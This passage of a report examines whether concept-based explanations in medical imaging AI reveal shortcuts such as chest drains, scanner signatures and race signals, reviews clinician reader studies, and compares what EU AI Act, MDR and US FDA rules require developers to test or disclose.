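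The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap marked bones outside the lungs, because bone density indicates age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice.

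These heatmaps contained a visible clue, which a list of only consolidation, opacities and effusion would lack, so clinicians would probably find a missing concept even harder to detect. However, the trial mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, and a clinician may have noticed the strange heatmap and still thought pneumonia was likely. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps differently, and they completed an online survey instead of treating patients.

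### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations that used named features. Their system looks for signs such as gray patterns, white lines and irregular vessels, and classifies a mole as melanoma if it detects at least two signs of melanoma. It lists the features it detected and outlines their locations in the image. To train it, the researchers had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 images.

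In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

| Measure | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all moles | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the system's diagnosis had raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2%, but the further increase with explanations was not significant. Explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system (by 17.5%), their confidence in their own diagnoses (by 12.3%), and their overall agreement with the system. The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 1.2 points to an increase of 10.9. Every clinician went through the phases in the same order,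 so practice could account for some of these changes.

The explanations therefore affected trust much more clearly than accuracy. Trust is useful when it is warranted, but the clinicians trusted the system about equally whether it displayed high or low certainty. When they agreed with its diagnosis, they trusted it slightly more if the features it listed resembled those they had chosen themselves (correlation 0.087, statistically significant).

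A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain in accuracy. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The explanations helped 34 of them, hurt 20 and made no difference to 22. Together, the two studies suggest that concept explanations give a small benefit on average, but not to every clinician.

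Training on named features may also have made the system less reliant on shortcuts outside the mole. Its average Grad-CAM heat was 35.9 times as strong inside the mole as outside, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. But its list of criteria doesn't include ink or rulers. If either raised the score for "gray patterns", the explanation would list gray patterns instead of the ink or ruler.

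### Concepts and heatmaps in small studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of these, 37 covered attribution methods and only six covered concept-based ones. They conclude that concept-based explanations are promising, and that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinion of a system without improving their diagnoses.

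The most direct comparison of attribution maps and concept explanations comes from three studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps as hard to understand, untrustworthy and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten readers, such maps didn't improve lesion detection. In the third, seven readers used interactive concept explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and accuracy on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks.

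These studies had at most 27 readers in total, and their designs differed. The concept explanations were interactive, and the interactivity may have helped as much as the concepts did. Samples this small are normal in the field, where the median is ten clinicians per study. If seven out of ten radiologists find an explanation useful, the true share among all radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

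The larger studies in the review offer little evidence that heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw attribution maps. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes they made because of the maps were for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In another, 45 emergency department physicians who received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses. Among 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

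The best result from a large study of concept-based explanations concerns how useful clinicians find them. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of cases. Such opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. The review cites a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output.

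### Trust in an incomplete explanation

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the way persuasive explanations can create unwarranted trust, even when the advice is wrong. In a small example from the review by Ud Din and colleagues, six clinicians saw scores for named, concept-like attributes together with typical example images. They became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

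A missing concept makes this problem harder to correct, because checking the explanation doesn't reveal the omission. For example, the invented skin clinic's model relies on ink but lists only irregular pigment. Of every 100 moles it classifies as malignant, 62 have irregular pigment. For these, the display reads "irregular pigment: present", and a dermatologist who checks the mole will find that this is true. For the other 38, the display reads "absent", and the dermatologist might wonder why the model classified the mole as malignant.

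Such mismatches are useful clues, but a longer concept list would tend to make them rarer. With ten listed findings instead of one, a mole that the model classifies as malignant because of ink is more likely to show at least one of them. A language model that writes a fluent justification could hide the remaining mismatches. A more detailed explanation can therefore make a shortcut harder to notice if the list still omits it.

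In Zewe's article, Xu argues that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. Their expertise can protect a patient when the model's diagnosis is wrong. But 80 of the 100 moles in the example are malignant, and a dermatologist who agrees with the model about those has no reason to question how it reached that diagnosis.

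### Who has tested for missed shortcuts

Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly measured safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on deliberately misclassified images. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to make people reconsider, such as arguments for and against a diagnosis.

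Even these studies mostly measured whether people followed wrong advice. Clinicians can reject a wrong diagnosis without discovering the shortcut behind it, and they can also discover a shortcut when the model's diagnosis is right. Ud Din and colleagues discuss two further experiments relevant to what people notice alongside their review. In one, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes, although people had designed these explanations by hand. In the other, eye tracking showed that physicians didn't look more at heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

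The most direct test of shortcut detection is still the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which had 200 participants and did not specifically recruit clinicians. Only TCAV helped participants detect the shortcut, and only when they had been warned and the shortcut was one of TCAV's named concepts, so it was no longer a missing concept. Showing participants the training images that most influenced a prediction did not help.

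Under better conditions, clinicians can recognize features that an explanation doesn't list. The two dermatologists in the skin cancer audit by DeGrave and colleagues did so using pairs of generated images, but they were auditing classifiers rather than diagnosing patients.

None of the reader studies described here tested whether clinicians can detect a shortcut that a concept explanation leaves out. A suitable experiment would use two models with the same concept list and similar accuracy, only one of which relies on an unlisted feature. Each clinician would see cases from one model, decide whether they would use it, and describe what they think it relies on. The model without the shortcut is needed as a control because clinicians who expect a trick may distrust any model. If 40% of the clinicians shown each model reject it, the explanations haven't helped them tell the two apart.

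## What regulators require, and whether it covers missing concepts

Clinicians are poorly placed to notice a feature that an explanation leaves out. Developers have the training data, the model's internal values and months to test, so a law that reveals missing concepts would have to work mainly through developers. European and American rules require explanation, meaning information about how a model works or reaches its output, and testing, meaning evidence that it performs well for the patients and equipment it will be used with. Testing can reveal the harm a shortcut causes even if nobody identifies the shortcut.

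This section compares the rules by whether full compliance would have required three hypothetical developers to discover or disclose the features their models rely on. Each developer has a chest X-ray model that detects a collapsed lung. One model relies on chest drains, another on a scanner's signature, and the third on the signal that reveals a patient's race.

### Medical devices under the AI Act

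The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under a law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses such as selecting job applicants and scoring credit.

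Software that reads medical images normally qualifies as a product because Annex I of the EU AI Act includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software, need an assessment by a notified body, an organization officially authorized to check products. AI inside a larger product, such as a CT scanner, can qualify as a safety component. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), safety components include AI whose failure would endanger health, and false negatives and false positives can count as failures.

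In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Taylor Wessing recounts that MedTech Europe, BVMed and other industry associations wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a section of Annex I where most of the Act's duties would not apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the final text made that move only for machinery. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on June 16, and the EU published it on July 24. Medical devices remain high-risk, and the Act's duties for them start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

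If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the AI Act's new duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray reader that relies on chest drains could therefore stay on the market after 2028 without any examination under the Act. Retraining the network might count as a significant change, so a manufacturer that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason not to retrain.

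The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. Taylor Wessing notes that the Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would revise the MDR and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept that proposal. Redacción Médica reported on November 25 in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament would vote in December.

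Until August 2028, AI image readers must comply only with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer must also manage risks throughout the device's life, validate the software, describe the device's performance and remaining risks in the instructions, and keep collecting evidence after sale. The MDR does not specifically require an explanation of an AI model's output.

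The MDR would cover the three features only indirectly. A manufacturer that knew its model missed untreated collapsed lungs would have to treat this as a risk. But the MDR doesn't list the comparisons that would reveal the problem, and a clinical evaluation that pooled patients with and without drains could show good overall sensitivity. A careful notified body might request separate results for each group, but only if its reviewers thought of drains.

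### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act seems the most relevant provision, because it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only decisions that a deployer (here, the hospital) bases on output from a high-risk system "listed in Annex III". The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights.

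The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is tied to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, as AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, stresses. Diagnostic imaging isn't among the uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, so an image reader that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the right more broadly, as a duty on deployers of high-risk systems in general. The wording of Article 86 doesn't support that reading, which would give most patients whose scans go through an AI model a right to an explanation.

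Some cases are borderline. One entry in Annex III covers systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, discusses an example from the draft guidelines in which software records patients' gait and assigns them to early or advanced stages of disease. The example counts as biometric categorization because health data are sensitive.

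It is unclear whether scans fit the same description. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define biometric data more broadly than data protection law does, because the data don't need to identify anyone. A chest X-ray records physical characteristics, and a diagnosis is health data. But the draft's examples are faces, fingerprints, hand veins, gait and heart signals. Extending the entry to ordinary diagnostic scans would bring much of radiology into Annex III, and the legislators could have listed radiology there by name if they had wanted to include it. The draft isn't binding, so it doesn't settle the question.

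Emergency triage is another borderline case. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes software that prioritizes patients in emergency departments "without" clinical assessment or diagnostic functions. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both sets of rules to a triage tool that is also a medical device. Software that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's reading list might then fall under Article 86, although it prioritizes images by looking for disease. The same page includes systems that decide who is eligible for a mammogram invitation, but those don't read the images.

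Even where Article 86 applies, it would not reveal any of the three features. The hospital must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It could truthfully tell a patient that software had flagged the X-ray as urgent and that a radiologist had confirmed a collapsed lung. This explanation would be legally complete without mentioning drains, scanners or race, and the hospital probably wouldn't know whether the software had used them.

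Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to refer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Ankolekar points out that these must be decisions "based solely on automated processing", while in medicine a clinician normally makes the final decision. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

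The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could make the same argument about a hospital whose doctors routinely follow a model's output. It is uncertain whether a court would extend a ruling about credit to a radiologist who also looks at the image.

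### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers what the developer tells the hospital. It applies to image readers from August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

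The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also describe any "known or foreseeable" circumstance of normal use or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase "known or foreseeable" matters more for missing concepts because it can cover a problem the developer should have anticipated but didn't find.

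Researchers have documented the problem that chest drains pose for models that detect collapsed lungs, so a developer would find it hard to argue that lower sensitivity in patients without a drain was unforeseeable. Loss of accuracy on unfamiliar scanners is also foreseeable, but a general warning about other equipment would probably satisfy the requirement. A hospital wouldn't learn from such a warning that the model responds to the noise of one particular machine.

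Article 13 is hardest to apply to the race signal. A patient's race is not obviously a "circumstance", and the developer must give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". If the developer had measured a large gap in missed disease between racial groups, leaving it out of the instructions would be difficult to defend. If the model used the race signal but no gap had been measured, Article 13 does not clearly require the developer to mention the signal.

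The article covers explanation features in even less detail. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a product shows only a score, there may be nothing to describe. The developer of a product that lists concepts would need to describe that function, but wouldn't have to measure how much of the model's behavior the concepts cover. The requirement that instructions be correct might still help, because a manual would be wrong if it stated that the diagnosis rested on three named findings when the developer knew that a drain could change it.

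Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming that bias in the Act.

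A radiologist who knows about automation bias still doesn't know what a particular model relies on. Of the three features, only the drain is visible on the X-ray, and a radiologist would have to compare many cases to suspect that it influences the model. The reader studies give little reason to expect radiologists to do this in routine work. Article 14 allows for "interpretation tools", but a developer could meet it with a concept list that omits all three features, as long as the overseer can interpret the list and reject the model's output.

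### The data duties

Article 10 is the provision most likely to uncover a shortcut, although it concerns the data rather than the explanation. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists what developers must do with their training, validation and test data. They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

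That last requirement helps with the chest drain problem. A developer who uses X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" assumes that they represent patients whose collapsed lung a doctor has yet to discover. To check this, the developer would have to find out when the X-rays were taken, and would learn that many show patients already in treatment. A thorough developer would therefore probably find that drains predict the label, but a less thorough one could write down the assumption and check the diagnoses without ever looking at the timing.

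Article 10 requires data sets to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. A developer who sells to hospitals with four makes of scanner should therefore include all four, or be able to justify leaving one out. Including them would probably reveal any large difference in performance between makes, but may not reveal the traces that an individual machine leaves in its images. A data set can also contain every make even though most of the ill patients were scanned on just one.

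The examination for bias also covers race, because it must consider biases that lead to unlawful discrimination. A new Article 4a permits developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Cuatrecasas notes that Article 4a itself doesn't oblige anyone to carry out such checks. Article 10 still requires an examination for bias, but many European hospitals don't record patients' race, so permission to use race data is of little help to developers who rely on those hospitals' data.

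None of these practices requires the developer to inspect the trained model for unexpected features. Testing can still reveal a shortcut that the data review misses, but only if it compares the right patients.

### American device rules

In the United States, the best-known requirement for an explanation doesn't apply to software that analyzes medical images. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, on the condition that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance it revised in January 2026. Image-analysis software can't qualify for the exemption, so it is generally a medical device whether or not it meets that condition.

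The exemption suits programs that work from written information, so Congress attached the review condition to software that can meet it relatively easily. If a program's only input is a list of findings that a radiologist typed, the doctor can see everything it received. An image-reading program's input also contains scanner noise and the race signal, so a list of findings can't show the doctor the full basis of its output.

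The main requirements for devices concern testing. The federal regulation on radiological triage software, which flags urgent scans, requires a test set with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate the device's performance in each (21 CFR 892.2080). Its examples include subgroups defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and "image acquisition characteristics". The labeling must also describe situations in which the device may fail or perform worse than expected.

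This comes closer to covering the chest drain than any of the European provisions do. A drain is a clinically relevant confounder for a model that detects collapsed lungs, so the developer should test the model separately on patients without one. An FDA reviewer who knows the research could insist on that test. Acquisition characteristics would include the make of the scanner, and testing by make might expose the effects of a scanner signature without identifying the signature itself. Race isn't among the examples, though a reviewer could treat racial groups as important subgroups too.

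The FDA published broader draft guidance for AI devices in January 2025, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. It was still a draft in October 2026, and guidance of this kind doesn't bind developers even when it is final. The draft warns that a model may learn features specific to a scanner or clinic that have little to do with the patient's condition. It recommends describing data sources and reporting performance for subgroups, including racial groups. A developer who followed it would probably find a large performance gap between scanners or racial groups, but would not have to explain what in the image caused it.

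In August 2026 the FDA also issued a paper on generative AI, a category that includes programs that draft radiology reports. That paper isn't binding either. In October, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

A different set of federal rules covers certified electronic health record software. Since 2025, vendors have had to give hospitals a "model card" for the predictive tools they supply, describing each tool's inputs, training data, validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A model card could help a hospital learn whether a developer had tested the tool on different patient groups. But the requirement covers only tools supplied by the record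 vendor, so image-reading AI that a hospital buys from another company usually has no model card.

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also published a shared set of transparency principles in June 2024. These voluntary principles encourage developers to tell users about a device's performance, known biases, failure modes and gaps in its evidence, and to describe the model's logic when that information is available. A developer who hasn't looked for shortcuts has none to report under these principles. British rules may change further, since the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes recommendations for a future framework.

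### Comparing the three features

The table shows what each rule would probably require a developer to discover or disclose. Several entries depend on how regulators interpret broad wording, and no court has settled them.

| Rule | Chest drain | Scanner signature | Race signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Article 10 (data) | Probably the link between drains and labels | Differences in equipment, but not the signature | Possible bias, if hospitals record race |
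| AI Act, Article 13 (instructions) | A foreseeable loss of sensitivity | A general loss of accuracy | Group results "when appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| US regulation on radiological triage software | Probably results without a drain | Results by type of image acquisition | Nothing specific |
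| FDA draft of January 2025 (not binding) | Nothing specific | Results by site and equipment | Results by racial group |

Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act are the provisions most focused on understanding a model's output, but they do the least to reveal the features that concept-based explanations leave out. The rules on data and testing do more, but mostly by showing how those features affect performance. A developer could learn that a model misses more disease on images from one scanner and still not know whether it relies on that scanner's signature or performs poorly on blurred images.

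Whether testing reveals a performance gap between scanners depends partly on how many patients it includes. Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs on scanner A and 80% on scanner B. With 30 patients with collapsed lungs per scanner, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 28 percentage points, so the developer could easily dismiss the gap as chance. With 300 per scanner, it runs from about 4 to 16 points. The AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't set a minimum number of patients.

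Testing at more hospitals helps detect a model's reliance on scanner differences more than its reliance on chest drains. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that relies on seeing a drain could perform equally well at ten hospitals and still miss untreated patients at all of them. To detect this, the developer would need to separate test patients by treatment, which is not usually done. Testing by race requires patient records that include race and labels that are equally accurate for every group, since a test can't detect a model's errors if the labels contain the same errors.

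### Should the law require explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that regulators should not make explainability a condition of clinical use. They thought current explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that developers should instead test models rigorously, both where they were built and elsewhere. The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, using the example of lithium, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works.

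The reader studies largely support this position, since explanations changed clinicians' trust more reliably than they changed clinicians' accuracy. The comparison with drugs is weaker, because a model that relies on a scanner signature may work differently in a new hospital, whereas a lithium tablet would not. Validation would therefore have to continue at each new site and after every important equipment change.

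Someone also has to choose which comparisons to make during validation. Nobody divides patients by chest drain, skin texture or X-ray tube voltage without a reason to suspect that it matters. Researchers have found some of those reasons by examining models, for example with altered skin images. Explanation methods can therefore help developers decide what to test, even if they don't help clinicians with individual patients. This is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, which is about explanations of individual results.

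Supporters of a right to explanation have a different purpose. BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or wrong decisions without knowing why they were made. Ankolekar applies this to a patient whose radiologist receives an 87% probability of cancer and a heatmap. When the patient asks why the computer gave that result, the radiologist can't answer.

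The argument is strong when an institution makes a decision that the person affected has few other ways to contest, such as refusing a loan. In diagnosis, a patient can also get a second reading or another scan, which checks the result without depending on the model's explanation. An explanation that omits the decisive feature could also make the result harder to challenge. For example, a patient told that the model found no pleural line would have no reason to suspect that it had relied on a drain.

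Ankolekar's own proposal depends less on explanation methods than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. A useful explanation for patients would include what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limitations (such as weaker performance for certain groups) and the alternatives. Developers could supply most of this from validation results. Ankolekar also warns that demands for transparency may push developers toward simpler, less accurate models. The risk is real but not inevitable, since concept bottleneck models performed as well as ordinary networks on the knee X-rays.

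The industry mainly objects to duplication. Device manufacturers must already manage risks, produce clinical evidence and undergo an outside assessment, and the AI Act requires them to document much of this again. Taylor Wessing notes that the necessary standards and assessment infrastructure weren't ready when legislators postponed the Act's duties. Experts at a Barcelona conference also called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

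TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, disagrees. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warns against using the MDR reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. After the health committee's vote, it added that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Like the manufacturers, TÜV-Verband isn't neutral, because its members earn money from such checks.

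For missing concepts, it matters little which law contains a duty. The MDR could require the same data review as Article 10 of the AI Act, with one assessment and one set of documents. But a reform that dropped the data duties without replacing them would remove the European provision most likely to expose a missing concept such as a chest drain. Losing the right in Article 86 would matter little to radiology patients, because most of them don't have it.

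### What a rule on incomplete explanations could require

None of these rules requires a developer to report how much of a model's behavior its explanation covers. A regulator could add this requirement for products that present a list of concepts as the reason for a diagnosis. The simplest version would be a completeness score, calculated with yes-or-no concepts on images from several hospitals. The score is easy to print in a manual, but it can be high even when a listed concept only appears alongside the feature the model uses.

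A regulator could also require developers to measure how much the model's score varies between patients who have identical concept values:

unexplained share = average variance of the score within groups of patients with the same concepts / variance of the score across all patients

Suppose the explanation lists a pleural line as present for half of the patients and absent for the other half. Patients with the line score 0.7 or 0.9, and those without it score 0.1 or 0.3, with each score equally common within its group. The variance is 0.01 within each group and 0.10 across all patients, so the concept leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The developer would then have to look for why patients with the same explanation get different scores.

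Part of an unexplained share may be harmless, because a large and a small collapsed lung can both count as "present" and a good model should be more confident about the large one. The measure can also understate the problem. At the invented skin clinic where pigment and ink agree in 95% of photographs, the unexplained share would be only 19%, even though the model relies entirely on ink.

Changing the image while keeping the listed concepts fixed is more informative. A developer could take 200 X-rays on which the model reports a collapsed lung, erase the drain, leave the lungs as they are and run the model again. If the result changed to negative in 60 X-rays, but in only four when the developer instead erased a similar patch elsewhere, the drain would be affecting the diagnosis. For pathology, the developer could scan the same slides on several scanners. The report to the hospital would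 list each feature tested, the method and how many diagnoses changed.

This works for features that someone has thought of and can alter. Professional societies could maintain lists of known shortcuts for each specialty, such as drains, pacemakers and position markers for chest X-rays, or ink, rulers and hair for skin photographs. Developers would report a result for every item or state that they hadn't tested it. The race signal couldn't be handled this way, because nobody knows what to erase from the image. Developers could instead report error rates for each group, along with the results of a test that removes information about race from the model's internal values.

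The work involved would vary widely. Rounding concept scores and repeating an accuracy test takes little time. Rescanning slides requires access to several machines, and radiologists need to check edited X-rays because a clumsy edit can change the diagnosis by itself. An open-ended search, like the audit of five skin cancer classifiers, takes the most work, with weeks of computing and many hours of specialists' time. A small company might have to repeat such work after every major update.

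Developers could also optimize for the completeness score. Requiring yes-or-no concepts would limit leakage, but they could still raise the score by adding dozens of vaguely relevant concepts. A manual that reports 95% completeness might also lead clinicians to trust an explanation that fails in the patients for whom it matters.

A rule that applied only to products with concept explanations would give developers a reason to remove the explanations and show only a score. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the tests on altered images for every imaging AI product, and the completeness figures only from developers who advertise their concepts as the reason for a diagnosis. In Europe, some of this could go into the technical standards for Articles 10 and 13 without a new law. Manufacturers would then know in advance which features to test, but they would have to pay for tests that the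 MDR doesn't specifically require today.
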